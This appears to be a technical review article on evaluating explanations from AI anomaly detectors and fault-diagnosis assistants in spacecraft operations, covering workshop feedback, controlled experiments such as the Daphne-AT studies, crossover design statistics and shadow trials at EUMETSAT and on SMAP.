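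The anomaly service explains a detector's output on request. The user specifies the model, the data to explain, the level of detail and the context, which includes the mission and the reader's role. The service gets the technical details from the model's server, runs the explanation method and formats the result as an interactive web page or a data file.

Operations engineers can see the full LIME ranking and the CoMTE comparison, while managers get only a short summary. If LIME gives a wheel current a weight of 0.31 and a wheel temperature a weight of 0.30 (invented values), an engineer can see that they are almost tied. A manager, who may have to make the more consequential decision, couldn't see this from a one-line summary that names only the current. Testing the engineers' report therefore wouldn't validate the managers' version.

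Kotowski and colleagues held several workshops to collect ideas and feedback, and developed the web report in consultation with expert users. They then ran the service on anomalies from the simulated CATS dataset, and spacecraft operations engineers reviewed the results. They do not report how many engineers took part, what the engineers had to do or what the engineers concluded, and they report no measurement of the engineers' decisions.

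CATS also limits the review because it contains conspicuous anomalies in a generic system. The engineers could judge whether the report was readable, but they could not draw on their knowledge of a real spacecraft. The team could also have used the dataset's root-cause labels to calculate how often LIME ranked the labelled channel first, but the paper does not report this.

The team also tested its software in an ESOC computing environment and was working to integrate it with the centre's AI platform. The tests are evidence that the software works on the agency's systems, but they do not show how a flight control team would use it during a mission.

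Kotowski and colleagues acknowledge that AI for space operations still has a "relatively low" technology readiness level (TRL), which rates how far a technology has been proven on a nine-step scale. Few such applications are in use, so the team struggled to find real examples of explanation problems and instead proposed realistic scenarios, which they reviewed repeatedly with end users. The reviews were also meant to teach the users about explainable AI, which may have made them more favourable to it.

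### Highlighting the sources of a summary

The project's tool for summarising mission reports highlights the source passages behind each point. It estimates their influence on the language model using attention and feature ablation. Attention is the set of weights the model applies to each part of the text as it generates the summary, while feature ablation removes parts of the text and records how the output changes.

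The published example illustrates the difference between influencing an answer and supporting it. The model's answer describes Earth as the third planet from the Sun, with a magnetic field, and the only world known to have life. Two of the three highlighted passages, with scores of 1.00 and 0.51, support this answer. The third, with a score of 0.40, is about water covering about 71 per cent of Earth's surface, which the answer doesn't mention. That passage may have influenced the model, in which case the highlighting is faithful. But a controller who sees three highlighted passages in a mission report could easily assume that all three support the summary.

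The highlighting is still useful to someone who reads the passages, but the team does not report testing whether users read them or whether reading them helps users catch more errors. The team also lists long computation times as a limitation, which would matter most during an urgent investigation.

### AISHGO's incident assistant and monitoring tool

Some of the people who showed interest in ESA's explanation service were working on AISHGO (AI for Automation of Satellite Health Monitoring and Ground Operations), an ESA-funded project that produced two tools for ESOC and DLR's German Space Operations Center. Policella, Martinez and colleagues (2025) report in *Innovating Space Operations with AI* that validating their solutions in simulations and real-world scenarios confirmed the solutions' practical value.

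The most concrete result concerns atomic clocks at ground stations. The team analysed five years of data from the stations at Cebreros in Spain and Malargüe in Argentina, along with maintenance tickets and the manufacturer's reports. An early version of the software detected several past problems, on average about a week in advance, including one that staff had missed at the time. This is encouraging evidence about detection but not about explanations, and the paper does not give the number of false alarms.

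The first of the two tools, an incident assistant, helps ground station engineers investigate problems. Its language model, called Engi, retrieves relevant logs, reports and emails, and writes an answer based on them. A second model then checks whether the retrieved documents support the answer. The assistant also suggests a root-cause category. One way it does this is to find the *k* most similar past incidents and choose the most common category among them:

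$$\hat{c}=\arg\max_{c}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\mathbb{1}\left[c_j=c\right]$$

Here $c_j$ is the category of the *j*-th similar incident. If three of the five closest incidents were antenna problems and two were receiver problems, the assistant suggests an antenna problem. This explanation is easy to follow because an engineer can open those five cases and check the comparison.

However, the suggestion can only be as accurate as the old categories. The engineer who notices a problem assigns the first category, and more experienced colleagues may change it later without officially recording why. If engineers have often classified receiver faults as antenna faults, the assistant will repeat their mistake and provide convincing precedents for it.

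The second tool monitors telemetry for "signatures", combinations of events that operators define themselves, such as an onboard unit changing its configuration without a command. The software trains a classifier to distinguish telemetry that precedes a match from telemetry at unrelated times. SHAP then ranks the parameters that the classifier relied on. As with the Euclid temperature study, the ranking explains an additional model and shows statistical associations. A parameter that regularly changes before a reconfiguration could be its cause, an early symptom or part of the same routine.

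Policella and colleagues say they quantified the impact of their tools with performance indicators, but the paper defines the indicators without giving their values. The table shows a selection.

| Indicator | Use | What a value would measure |
|---|---|---|
| User adoption | Incident investigation | Whether many people try the tool and keep using it |
| Contextual information | Incident investigation | How many fewer files engineers have to check |
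| Predictive accuracy | Clock maintenance | Whether warnings are correct, while the tool runs without anyone relying on it |
| Time saved | Signature monitoring | How much less time checks and reports take |
| AI integration | Signature monitoring | How much potential users see in adding AI |

Some of these indicators would be valuable measurements of the tools, but none would isolate the benefit of the explanations, which requires comparing a tool with and without them. The last indicator is purely an opinion. The first version of the signature tool had no working AI functions, so any feedback on its AI was about an idea.

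User feedback shaped both tools, and users at both centres were testing Engi's answers when the paper was written. The project also runs tests with a standard set of questions and annotated source documents, repeating each question several times because the answers vary. The paper gives no results from either kind of test, so its published evidence on users shows only that they were consulted.

### Prototypes for satellite fleets and an icy moon

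In April 2026, the Aerospace Corporation, an American non-profit research organisation, and Google announced a prototype for resolving anomalies in large satellite fleets. According to the corporation's *Aerospace and Google Public Sector Collaborate to Modernize Satellite Anomaly Resolution* (2026), on-call engineers often spend critical minutes comparing data from separate screens to decide whether an alarm is a real threat. The prototype brings the data together, links anomalies to recent payload activity or space weather, and suggests possible root causes.

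One example in the announcement is a momentum wheel that oscillates only when a particular payload is active. Noticing this could save an engineer a long search. The engineer would still have to find out whether the payload is shaking the wheel or the spacecraft is making small pointing corrections whenever it uses that payload.

The announcement reports no test with users and no figure for the minutes saved. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Aerospace and Google collaborate on AI for satellite operations* calls the tool an early demonstration and says that operators remain responsible for decisions. Nine days after the announcement, the company's news page listed an item headlined *Aerospace Corp., Google Public Sector Deploy AI Tool to Cut Satellite Anomaly Response Time* (2026). In the announcement, Google only looks forward to operational use, although the headline could suggest that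 the tool was already in service and had made engineers faster.

AI Space Cortex is experimental software for controlling a lander on an icy moon such as Europa. In *AI Space Cortex*, Touma, Daş and colleagues (2025) tested it on a lander testbed at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory. A language model, GPT-4o, ranks possible places to dig, and an "explanation engine" shows ground staff the reasons for the ranking. The display marks a site green if the estimated chance of a successful scoop is at least 80 per cent, orange if it is 60 to 79 per cent and red if the site is unsuitable. Operators can choose a different site or change how much risk the lander may take.

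One sample explanation ranks a site first because of "possible hydrated minerals". The camera records colour and distance, and Touma and colleagues acknowledge that the model infers likely scientific value from its training without strictly classifying minerals, but an operator might still read the explanation as a measurement. The estimate of whether the lander can scoop the material is better supported, because the robotic arm presses a probe into the ground and measures the resistance.

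On a real mission, the lander would choose its site before anyone on Earth could read the explanation on the display, unless it waited. On the testbed, the software took 8 minutes and 40 seconds from taking the picture to confirming a site, but a radio signal from Europa would take over half an hour to reach Earth. The lander could also communicate with Earth for only about 40 hours during each of Europa's 85-hour orbits. Touma and colleagues' description of the explanation engine covers what operators can see and change, but includes no measurements of how well they use it.

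### Trust can rise while decisions get worse

In ESA's project, Kotowski and colleagues list building trust as the first use of their anomaly service, by increasing users' confidence in the model's predictions. They also include overreliance, where a prediction has too much influence on a person's decision, in their catalogue of security risks. Whether more confidence helps or harms depends on whether the prediction is right.

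Suppose a tool diagnoses 100 faults, 60 correctly and 40 incorrectly. Following a correct diagnosis saves an engineer one hour, and following a wrong one wastes two. If engineers follow a fraction $a_R$ of the correct diagnoses and $a_W$ of the wrong ones, the hours saved are

$$H=60\,a_R-2\times 40\,a_W$$

The table compares three versions of this tool, using invented figures.

| Version | Correct diagnoses followed | Wrong diagnoses followed | All diagnoses followed | Hours saved |
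|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 30 of 60 | 20 of 40 | 50% | −10 |
| Persuasive explanation | 48 of 60 | 32 of 40 | 80% | −16 |
| Explanation that exposes errors | 48 of 60 | 8 of 40 | 56% | 32 |

Engineers trust the tool most by far when it gives the persuasive explanation, but that version produces the worst result. The explanation that exposes errors saves 32 hours, although engineers follow only slightly more diagnoses with it than with no explanation. In a questionnaire about trust, engineers would probably rate the persuasive version above the more useful one.

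Trust matters because a team that ignores every diagnosis gains nothing from the correct ones. But in this example, that team would still be 16 hours better off than the team with the persuasive explanation.

Workshops are also likely to produce overly favourable opinions. Developers demonstrate cases that work, so participants may never see a convincing explanation of a wrong diagnosis. Many participants helped design the tool or hope it will solve a problem they have. Even impartial engineers can only say whether an explanation seems helpful, because they cannot compare the decision they made with the one they would have made without it.

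### What workshops are good for

Workshops can establish which decision an explanation has to support. AISHGO's users insisted on a list of similar past incidents so that they could verify their conclusions without searching through hundreds or thousands of cases. The assistant now always displays this list.

They can also reveal problems that no explanation would solve. Ground station engineers receive incident logs in a daily email, and work shifts and the station's location can further delay the response to a critical incident, so even a perfect diagnosis may arrive too late to be of much use. For the atomic clocks, managers also asked for notifications and a record of maintenance actions, so they could see whether a repair had worked.

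Workshops are better at revealing flaws in an explanation than at showing that it is reliable. If several engineers misread a LIME weight as the probability that a component has failed, the developers have found a serious flaw and don't need a large sample to justify fixing it. Even if all the engineers read the weight correctly, the explanation may still point them to the wrong component.

Developers could learn more from these sessions by asking each engineer to write down a diagnosis before opening the explanation and another afterwards. If they used faults with known causes, they could count how many diagnoses improved and how many got worse. Some would improve because the engineer had more time to think, so the developers would also need a group that reviews the same alarms a second time without an explanation.

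## Controlled experiments with operators

To show that an explanation improves diagnosis, researchers must give comparable participants the same alarms with different kinds of help, then compare how accurately they diagnose the faults. The most relevant series of such experiments on spacecraft faults comes from Texas A&M University. These experiments concern an assistant for astronauts, and the published accounts do not describe any participants as flight controllers.

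### Four versions of one alarm

An experiment that isolates decision benefit, meaning the improvement that the explanation itself causes, needs four conditions. The example is the stopped cooler.

| Condition | What the participant sees besides the usual telemetry displays |
|---|---|
| No aid | Nothing |
| Alert only | "Anomaly in the cooled instrument" |
| Alert with explanation | The same alert, with the channels that raised the score |
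| Alert with uninformative explanation | The same alert, with text of similar length and layout that would fit any alarm |

*Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* argues for comparing explained AI predictions both with unexplained ones and with people who decide alone. Uninformative explanatory text can serve as a placebo. Suppose, with invented figures, that participants diagnose 50 of 100 faults with no aid, 60 with an alert, 66 with the alert and uninformative text, and 70 with the alert and a real explanation. The decision benefit is 70 − 60 = 10 faults, but the uninformative text alone adds six. Perhaps any text prompts people to open one more plot. If so, a line reading "check one more plot" would achieve most of the gain with almost no effort.

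A placebo explanation can easily mislead operators, which would make the real explanation look good by comparison. A random ranking of channels, for example, would send them to the wrong part of the spacecraft. A sentence such as "several readings departed from their usual pattern" is safer because it is true of every alarm. Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019) made this kind of comparison in *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, although they studied trust and perceived accuracy.

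Each condition also has to include cases in which the tool is wrong, such as a harmless manoeuvre flagged as a fault or a real fault blamed on the wrong part. Otherwise an explanation that merely persuades people would look excellent. If the tool is right in a fraction π of cases in service, the expected accuracy of the people using it is

$$A=\pi A_{\text{right}}+(1-\pi)A_{\text{wrong}}$$

Suppose an explanation raises people's accuracy from 80 to 90 per cent when the tool is right and lowers it from 60 to 40 per cent when the tool is wrong. Overall accuracy then rises from 78 to 85 per cent if the tool is right nine times out of ten, but falls from 70 to 65 per cent if it is right half the time. The explanation lowers overall accuracy whenever the tool is right in fewer than two-thirds of cases. Experimenters therefore need to report accuracy separately for cases where the tool is right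 and cases where it is wrong, so that each mission team can calculate the overall effect from how often its own tool is right.

### Scoring the answers

Before the first session, the experimenters should write down which diagnoses will count as correct. "Thermal problem" might be enough for a controller who only has to call the right specialist, but too vague for the specialist.

The time taken to find a fault is hard to score because participants who never find it have no finishing time. The average time for solved faults can rise even when a tool helps, because people may solve difficult faults they would otherwise abandon. It is fairer to set a time limit, count unsolved faults as unfinished at that limit, and report the proportion solved by each minute.

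Acceptance of wrong advice needs an equally careful definition. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026) distinguish overtrust (accepting incorrect recommendations) from undertrust (rejecting correct ones). They measured reliance by the agreement rate, which is the share of cases where the participant's final answer matches the tool's, and the switch rate, which is the share of initial disagreements where the participant changes to the tool's answer. Suppose a tool wrongly attributes a fault to a sensor in 20 cases and a participant agrees in 12, an agreement rate of 60 per cent. If the participant had already chosen the sensor in five of those 12 before seeing the tool's answer, they switched in only seven of the other 15 cases, a switch rate of 47 per cent. The switch rate is the better measure of the tool's influence, but it requires people to commit to a first answer, which they may not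 do in a real control room.

Researchers usually measure workload with the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire that covers mental demand, effort and frustration, among other things. They often measure situation awareness, a person's grasp of what is happening and what will happen next, with the Situational Awareness Rating Technique (SART). SART combines people's ratings of their own understanding, the demands on their attention and the attention they have to spare. But somebody who has missed a falling battery voltage doesn't know it, and may rate their understanding highly. Pausing the simulator and asking for the battery's state would catch the mistake. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Explanation Types in a Spaceflight-Relevant Human-Autonomy Teaming Task* (Boyer, Robinson and colleagues, 2026) compares types of explanation in a simulator by measuring performance, workload, trust, situation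 awareness and preference.

### Daphne-AT, an assistant for astronauts

On a flight to Mars, radio delays would prevent the crew from getting quick help from Earth. Daphne-AT is a virtual assistant that helps astronauts detect, diagnose and treat faults by themselves. Texas A&M Engineering describes the assistant's method as a mix of logic and data-driven decision-making.

In *Results from First Laboratory Testing of Virtual Assistant Daphne-AT*, Josan, Dutta and colleagues (2022) tested the first version of Daphne on 12 people with a background in science or engineering, whose average age was about 25. The participants worked on simulated faults in a habitat's life-support system, such as a failure of the unit that removes carbon dioxide from the air. Each participant tried to resolve five faults with Daphne and five without.

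| Measure (mean ± standard error) | Without Daphne | With Daphne | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faults resolved, out of 5 | 2.7 ± 0.4 | 4.1 ± 0.3 | 0.002 |
| Workload | 65.97 ± 4.81 | 45.53 ± 6.67 | 0.002 |
| Situation awareness | 4.41 ± 0.71 | 5.19 ± 0.56 | 0.052 |

The gain of 1.4 faults is large, at roughly 1.1 standard deviations when calculated from the standard errors. The journal version (Josan, Dutta and Abbott, 2024) also reports that participants needed less time. Total situation awareness did not change significantly, although the ratings for understanding and attentional demand improved.

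However, the comparison is between Daphne and no assistant, so the gain could have come entirely from the alarm, the diagnosis or the recommended treatment, with no contribution from explanations. *Virtual Assistants for Anomaly Treatment* (Dutta, 2022) outlines planned experiments on explanations, on letting the assistant start a conversation, and on combining its evidence with the crew's reports.

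*Effect of Explanations in AI-Assisted Anomaly Treatment for Human Spaceflight Missions* (Dutta, Josan and colleagues, 2022) tested how explaining a diagnosis affects performance, trust, workload and situation awareness. Participants received a diagnosis and a recommendation in both sessions, but Daphne explained the diagnosis in only one. These sessions correspond to the alert-only and explanation conditions above.

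Dutta, Josan and colleagues (2025) ran a larger experiment that also included wrong advice, reported in *Effects of Explanations and Accuracy on Human Performance and Trust*. They divided 30 people into three groups, which diagnosed faults with an assistant of high, medium or low accuracy. Each person completed one session with explanations and one without. Performance, trust, situation awareness and confidence were all higher with explanations, but the abstract does not report by how much.

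This study is the best direct evidence that explanations can help people diagnose spacecraft faults, but it conflicts with poor results from several other fields. The difference may be due to the task, since a life-support fault has a physical cause that a person can check against the readings, whereas a law-school question or a dog's breed may offer less to check. This can't be determined from the study because it didn't include an uninformative explanation for comparison. Its performance measures, correct diagnoses and time, also don't distinguish between accepting wrong advice and ignoring correct advice.

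Explanations raised trust, but the assistant's actual accuracy had no significant effect on it. This is a concern because trust should drop when a tool is often wrong. The difference between the two results may be partly statistical, since all 30 participants worked both with and without explanations, while the accuracy comparison was between groups of about ten. With two groups of ten, a difference must be about 1.3 standard deviations for a study to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it. The study may therefore have missed a moderate effect of accuracy on trust.

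Dutta, Josan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Explanations Helpful Under Uncertainty?*, studied when a longer explanation helps. In one session Daphne gave basic explanations, which expressed the likelihood of each diagnosis in words. In the other it gave numerical likelihoods and detailed justifications. Half the scenarios had an uncertain diagnosis. Performance was significantly worse in those scenarios, and the detailed explanations were particularly effective there. An operator could reasonably conclude that a tool should explain clear faults briefly and uncertain ones in more detail. However, the experiment compared only these two types of explanation, so it does not show whether either is better than a diagnosis with no explanation.

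Daphne has also been used in HERA, a NASA habitat on the ground where crews live as if they were in space. Sixteen astronaut-like participants used the assistant there during four 45-day missions. *Effects of Using a Virtual Assistant on Human Trust in Automation* (Josan, 2024) reports their trust scores as 25.95 ± 3.03 when they worked alone and 30.60 ± 3.14 in groups of four, compared with 30.67 ± 2.83 in the laboratory. The 4.72-point difference between the laboratory and solo sessions has a standard error of about 4.15, so chance could easily explain it. The scores also don't show whether the crews were right to trust Daphne.

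Josan and colleagues describe the laboratory participants as astronaut-like in the 2022 report, while *Evaluation of Trust in a Virtual Assistant Utilized for Enhancing Crew Autonomy* (Josan, 2024) describes them as university students and novices. Both descriptions can be true, but neither implies that they were operators. An engineer with ten years on one spacecraft may already know the information in an explanation and so gain less from it, but may also be much better at noticing when it is wrong.

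### Explaining a satellite's timetable

Researchers at the University of Strathclyde have built explanations for automated satellite schedulers. Their published tests score the explanations but do not measure operators' decisions.

Powell and Riccardi (2024), in *Explaining AI Decisions in Autonomous Satellite Scheduling via Computational Argumentation*, treat each possible action as a claim, with conditions that support or attack it. The program gives each condition a weight and adds up the weights. At second 208 of their example, the scheduler chose to send down an image of target 4, and the closest alternative was an image of target 7. The weights below are rounded.

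| Condition | Target 4 (chosen) | Target 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Power | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Mission goal | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Processed image ready | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Ground station in reach | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Scheduler's own probability for this action | 0.97 | 0.03 |
| Attack from other downlinks | −0.03 | −0.97 |
| Attack from other kinds of action | −0.66 | −0.66 |
| Total | 4.01 | 2.12 |

Powell and Riccardi conclude from the totals that the scheduler made a justifiable decision. But the two columns differ only in the scheduler's own probability and in the attack from other downlinks, which also comes from the scheduler's probabilities. In effect, the explanation only restates the scheduler's preference for target 4. An operator would still learn that target 7 was also feasible, which is useful, but not why it had to wait.

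A second example, the published calculation for target 10, has a different flaw. The method gives an invisible target a weight of −5, so that no amount of support can make the observation look possible. The satellite could not see target 10, but the calculation uses a weight of −1, which gives the impossible observation a total of 1.49 instead of −2.51. The chosen action still scores higher, so the mistake does no harm here, but an operator might catch this kind of mistake in a test with deliberately faulty explanations.

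Powell and Riccardi present three of the 9,000 actions in the example schedule. Later work lets operators ask about a schedule in ordinary language. *Question answering over knowledge graphs for explainable satellite scheduling* (2025) evaluates the answers for correctness, validity and linguistic quality. The doctoral thesis *Explainable AI in satellite scheduling* (2026), which combines language models with argumentation and structured databases, evaluates response accuracy, comprehension and language quality. These checks are sensible before involving operators, but they do not measure whether an operator finds out why an observation is missing or changes the request so that it fits.

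The four conditions would transfer easily to this task. Participants could repair a timetable with a missing observation with no aid, with a suggested change, with the same change and a reason, or with the same change and an uninformative reason. Some of the suggestions would have to break a constraint. The experimenters could then run each repaired schedule through the solver and count how many work, without relying on anyone's opinion.

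### Readable rules that people misread

The strongest warning against skipping operator experiments comes from a study outside the space field, on signal temporal logic (STL), a precise notation for rules about behaviour over time. For example, an STL rule can require a height to stay below 1.69 between seconds 470 and 491. Researchers often call such rules interpretable, and they are an obvious candidate for stating what an autonomous spacecraft may do.

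*STL* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) found 25 papers that claimed rules of this kind were interpretable, none of which had tested the claim on people other than its authors. It therefore asked 62 adults, some of them volunteers from the public and others researchers in formal methods, to judge whether a set of rules guaranteed that the blue team would win a game of capture the flag on a grid. Participants could answer that it did, that no plan could satisfy the rules, or that the rules allowed blue to lose. Each person judged 30 cases and earned more for correct answers.

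Average accuracy was 45 per cent, with a standard deviation of 20 points. Half of the rule sets were valid, so a participant who always answered "valid" could expect to score about 50 per cent.

Participants were right significantly more often than wrong on valid rules (effect size *d* = 0.82 standard deviations), but wrong more often than right on rules that allowed blue to lose (*d* = −1.12). Siu and colleagues suggest that participants looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. A controller who checks only whether a diagnosis could be true, and doesn't look for evidence against it, would make the same mistake.

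Participants saw the rules as formulas, English text or a decision tree, and the format made no significant difference to their accuracy. They tended to prefer the text, and a workshop would have recorded that preference and might have chosen the text because of it. Participants more familiar with formal methods tended to score a little higher (rank correlation 0.28). However, the 13 who knew the subject well were highly confident, and no less confident when they were wrong. *STL: Still Tricky Logic* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024) followed up with active learning, a teaching method in which people practise as they learn.

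Siu and colleagues do not apply their figures directly to real operations. Their participants were new to the task, while a spacecraft engineer would be trained and would know how often a given rule fails. Even so, the results show that people can draw the wrong conclusion from a rule that describes a system faithfully.

### Evidence from fraud analysts and clinicians

Space studies have not tested professionals making decisions in their own field with all the comparison conditions. *How Can I Choose an Explainer?* (Jesus, Belém et al., 2021) came closer, with fraud analysts judging real transactions. They saw the transaction data alone, the data with a model's score, or the data with the score and an explanation from LIME, SHAP or a third method. The analysts were slowest but most accurate with the data alone. Accuracy was lower with the score, and the explanations recovered only part of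 the loss. Without the data-only condition, the explanations would have appeared to be a success.

Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022) extended this experiment in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*. They brought the task closer to how analysts work in practice and found no evidence that the explanations added anything. Their conclusions differed sharply from those of the first study, although the field and the type of user were the same. An encouraging result from a simplified spacecraft simulator could likewise fail to hold in a more realistic task.

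*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that, on average, people working with an AI did worse than the better of the two working alone. Whether the AI explained itself made no significant difference. Because this average covers many tasks, it does not rule out a benefit for spacecraft faults, but anyone who claims one bears the burden of proof.

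In medicine, HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* (2026) describes research published in *Nature Medicine* that August. Clinicians performed best when they saw only the model's prediction. People relied on the AI more if they saw an explanation before forming their own view. According to the article, the findings suggest that committing to a first diagnosis may reduce overreliance. Spillner and colleagues tested this approach directly and found no evidence that it works. A flight control team that wants to require engineers to diagnose first should therefore test whether it helps, particularly because it takes time in an emergency.

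### Are there enough flight controllers?

A mission may have only two or three people who know a given subsystem, so operators will never run an experiment that needs hundreds of participants.

It usually needs far fewer, provided that each person works in every condition. This is a crossover design, and the Daphne experiments used it for explanations. In a comparison of two conditions, let *N* be the total number of people, σ the standard deviation of their scores and ρ the correlation between one person's scores in the two conditions. The variance of the estimated difference is

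$$V_{\text{separate}}=\frac{4\sigma^2}{N}\qquad V_{\text{crossover}}=\frac{2\sigma^2(1-\rho)}{N}$$

For the same precision, a crossover study needs (1 − ρ)/2 times as many people as a study with separate groups, where ρ is the correlation between each person's scores under the two conditions. With a correlation of 0.5, that is a quarter as many. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting an improvement of half a standard deviation, a study with separate groups needs about 128 people and a crossover about 34. For an improvement of a full standard deviation, the numbers are 34 and 10.

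The simulators that mission teams already use for rehearsals can supply the faults. If each participant works under all four conditions, the order matters because people improve with practice and get tired. The schedule below, repeated for each group of four participants, puts every condition in every position once and has each condition immediately follow every other exactly once.

| Participant | Session 1 | Session 2 | Session 3 | Session 4 |
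|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No aid | Alert | Empty text | Explanation |
| 2 | Alert | Explanation | No aid | Empty text |
| 3 | Explanation | Empty text | Alert | No aid |
| 4 | Empty text | No aid | Explanation | Alert |

In a crossover, participants carry what they learn from one session into the next, and no ordering of the conditions fully removes this effect. An engineer who learns from an explanation that a cold thermistor reading can mean a broken sensor will remember it in the next session, without explanations. This improves performance in the comparison condition, so the benefit of the explanations looks smaller than it is. Each participant should at least see any given fault only once, with the faults rotated among the conditions. If the tool's main purpose is learning, separate groups are better, even though they require more participants.

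Recruiting controllers from several missions would provide more participants, but they would have to work on a generic spacecraft that none of them knows well, which would lose some of the expertise they were recruited for. Before the controllers take part, students can help find confusing displays and check that the faults are neither trivial nor impossible.

Even a well-designed crossover experiment can be too small to measure the most important outcome, which is how often controllers accept wrong recommendations. Suppose 12 controllers each receive two wrong recommendations per condition, and together they accept 12 of the 24 with the bare alert and six of the 24 with the explanation. The error rate has halved, but if the explanation had no effect, a difference at least this large would still occur about 14 per cent of the time, assuming the decisions are independent. With four wrong recommendations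 per controller in each condition and the same error rates, that probability falls to about 2 per cent. At eight alarms per condition and ten minutes per alarm, the whole experiment would take each controller a little over five hours. But half of the recommendations would then be wrong, which might make the controllers warier than they would be of the same tool in service.

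## Trials beside flight control teams

A detector on a satellite has to work for years, far longer than the hours a simulator experiment takes. In that time, parts age, engineers retrain the models, and people may stop reading the reports. Operators can look for such problems in shadow operation, running a tool on live mission data beside the existing process without acting on its output alone. Trollope and colleagues give one of the most detailed public accounts of such a trial, from the Sentinel-3 satellites at EUMETSAT.

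### A plot and a score

The Sentinel-3 flight control team ran a nearest-neighbour detector and an autoencoder in parallel, hoping to use at least one in routine monitoring. Both received the same four statistics for each parameter on each orbit. An orbit takes 101 minutes, so each parameter yields about 100 data points a week.

The nearest-neighbour report has three scatter plots per parameter, which show the standard deviation against the minimum, the mean and the maximum. Black dots mark the training data. New orbits are green if normal, and otherwise yellow, orange or red as their distance from the training data increases. The autoencoder produced a single number per orbit, the reconstruction error, which the team plotted over time beside the telemetry and the alarm threshold.

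The two displays led to different conclusions about a regulated voltage whose mean had dropped within its usual range. In the scatter plots, the flagged orbits had lower means than the training data but otherwise normal values. An engineer could see at once why they were flagged and describe the reason to a colleague. The autoencoder flagged only one of these orbits. Trollope and colleagues think it had discarded the minimum and maximum, which took very few distinct values, but they could not explain why it missed most of the drop. They expect the team would have dismissed its one flag as a false alarm.

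The plots also showed that the two orbits flagged without explanation on another parameter were close to the training data, so the team could class the autoencoder's flags as false positives.

The score was better at showing change over time. One parameter looked steady for two weeks while its score climbed until it crossed the threshold. Such a climb may indicate slow ageing, and engineers could use its slope to schedule retraining before the flags start. A low score could also save an engineer from checking the unit's documentation, since some telemetry had steps and spikes that looked odd but did not raise the score.

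The scatter plots explain the nearest-neighbour detector's flags better than the autoencoder's, because the nearest-neighbour detector computes distances between the points they show. They can give reason to doubt an autoencoder's flag but cannot explain how the network produced it. Even for the nearest-neighbour detector, the plots are incomplete, because none of the three shows the mean against the maximum. If these normally rise together, an orbit with a high mean and a low maximum could be far from every stored orbit, yet lie among the black dots in all three plots.

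Trollope and colleagues emphasise that the choice of display does not depend on the algorithm. A team could plot the nearest-neighbour distance over time, or draw scatter plots for the autoencoder's flags. The trial therefore compared two combinations of detector and display. It also had no control group of engineers working through the same flags without the plots, and Trollope and colleagues do not report how long diagnoses took or how many were correct. Their conclusion that scatter plots help is a credible judgement from people who ran the trial, but they did not measure whether the plots improved decisions.

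### Harmless flags

ESA's *Novelty Detection* describes an earlier tool based on the assumption that new behaviour often signals a developing anomaly. ESA reports that the tool found anomalies on three missions well before the limit checks did, and that flight control engineers review its results daily. At EUMETSAT, however, much of the new behaviour was harmless.

Trollope and colleagues argue that a flag on harmless behaviour is still correct if the data really differ from the training data. Such a flag counts as a true positive and improves the detector's precision, although it wastes an engineer's time. They therefore propose another measure, "paranoia", which is the probability that an expert would consider a flagged outlier normal. If $TP_{\text{nov}}$ is the number of harmless novelties flagged, $TP_{\text{anom}}$ the number of anomalies flagged and $FP$ the number of false positives,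 then

$$\text{precision}=\frac{TP_{\text{nov}}+TP_{\text{anom}}}{TP_{\text{nov}}+TP_{\text{anom}}+FP}\qquad \text{paranoia}=\frac{TP_{\text{nov}}+FP}{TP_{\text{nov}}+TP_{\text{anom}}+FP}$$

In an invented example, a report contains 40 flags, of which 3 are anomalies, 30 are harmless novelties and 7 are false positives. Precision seems high at 33/40, or 82.5 per cent, but paranoia is 37/40, or 92.5 per cent, because only 3 flags lead an engineer to a real problem.

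Trollope and colleagues want a detector to combine low paranoia with high accuracy, precision and sensitivity, because one with low paranoia can still miss anomalies. If the threshold were so high that the detector raised only one flag, on a real anomaly, its paranoia would be zero even if it missed the other two anomalies.

An explanation does not change how many harmless flags a detector raises, but it can help engineers dismiss them faster. If dismissing each one takes 30 minutes without a plot and five minutes with one, plots cut the time spent on the 37 harmless flags from 18.5 hours to about three. These times are also invented, but a shadow trial could measure the real ones. The trial would also have to check that engineers with the plots don't dismiss the three anomalies just as quickly.

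EUMETSAT published no values for accuracy, precision, sensitivity or paranoia. Monitoring all 46,000 parameters would have overloaded the team, so the trial used a selection that deliberately included known anomalies and noisy parameters. Values based on that selection would not have fairly represented either detector, and the autoencoder's settings also changed during the trial. Trollope and colleagues say only that both tools are highly accurate once the training data are well defined.

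Any published figures would also have depended on the team's scoring rules, since different rules could give a different precision for the same flags. The team counted a spike in the mean alone as a false positive if it lasted less than an orbit, and any lasting change, however small, as a true positive.

Even rare false alarms are a problem when thousands of parameters are monitored. *Applying Machine Learning to Routine Satellite Ground Segment Operations* (Schlag, Schefels and Helmsauer, 2023) calculates that one false positive per parameter per year would mean about 30 a day across 10,000 parameters. A common setting for the EUMETSAT autoencoder treats the most extreme 0.3 per cent of the training data as novel. At about 5,200 orbits a year, that would produce roughly 16 flags per parameter per year even if nothing changed, or over 40 a day for 1,000 parameters. Rules that suppress or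 combine flags would reduce this number.

### False alarms in the SMAP pilot

NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory piloted an anomaly detector called Telemanom on SMAP, a satellite that measures soil moisture. *Detecting Spacecraft Anomalies Using LSTMs and Nonparametric Dynamic Thresholding* (Hundman, Constantinou and colleagues, 2018) describes the detector, which ESA's benchmark later adapted. From October 2017, Telemanom monitored over 700 channels in near real time and found several confirmed anomalies. Each channel has its own model, so engineers know which channel raised an alarm and don't have to search a whole subsystem for it.

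In tests on archived SMAP data, Telemanom's precision was 85.5 per cent (59 detected anomalies and 10 false alarms). Hundman and colleagues call their precision figures "overly optimistic" compared with the live system. The tests used only channels with a known anomaly and only about five days of data around it, whereas most channels in service have no anomalies on most days.

The tests covered 429,735 one-minute values, equivalent to 298 days of data from a single channel. If all 700 channels produced false alarms at the rate seen in the tests, engineers would receive roughly 23 a day.

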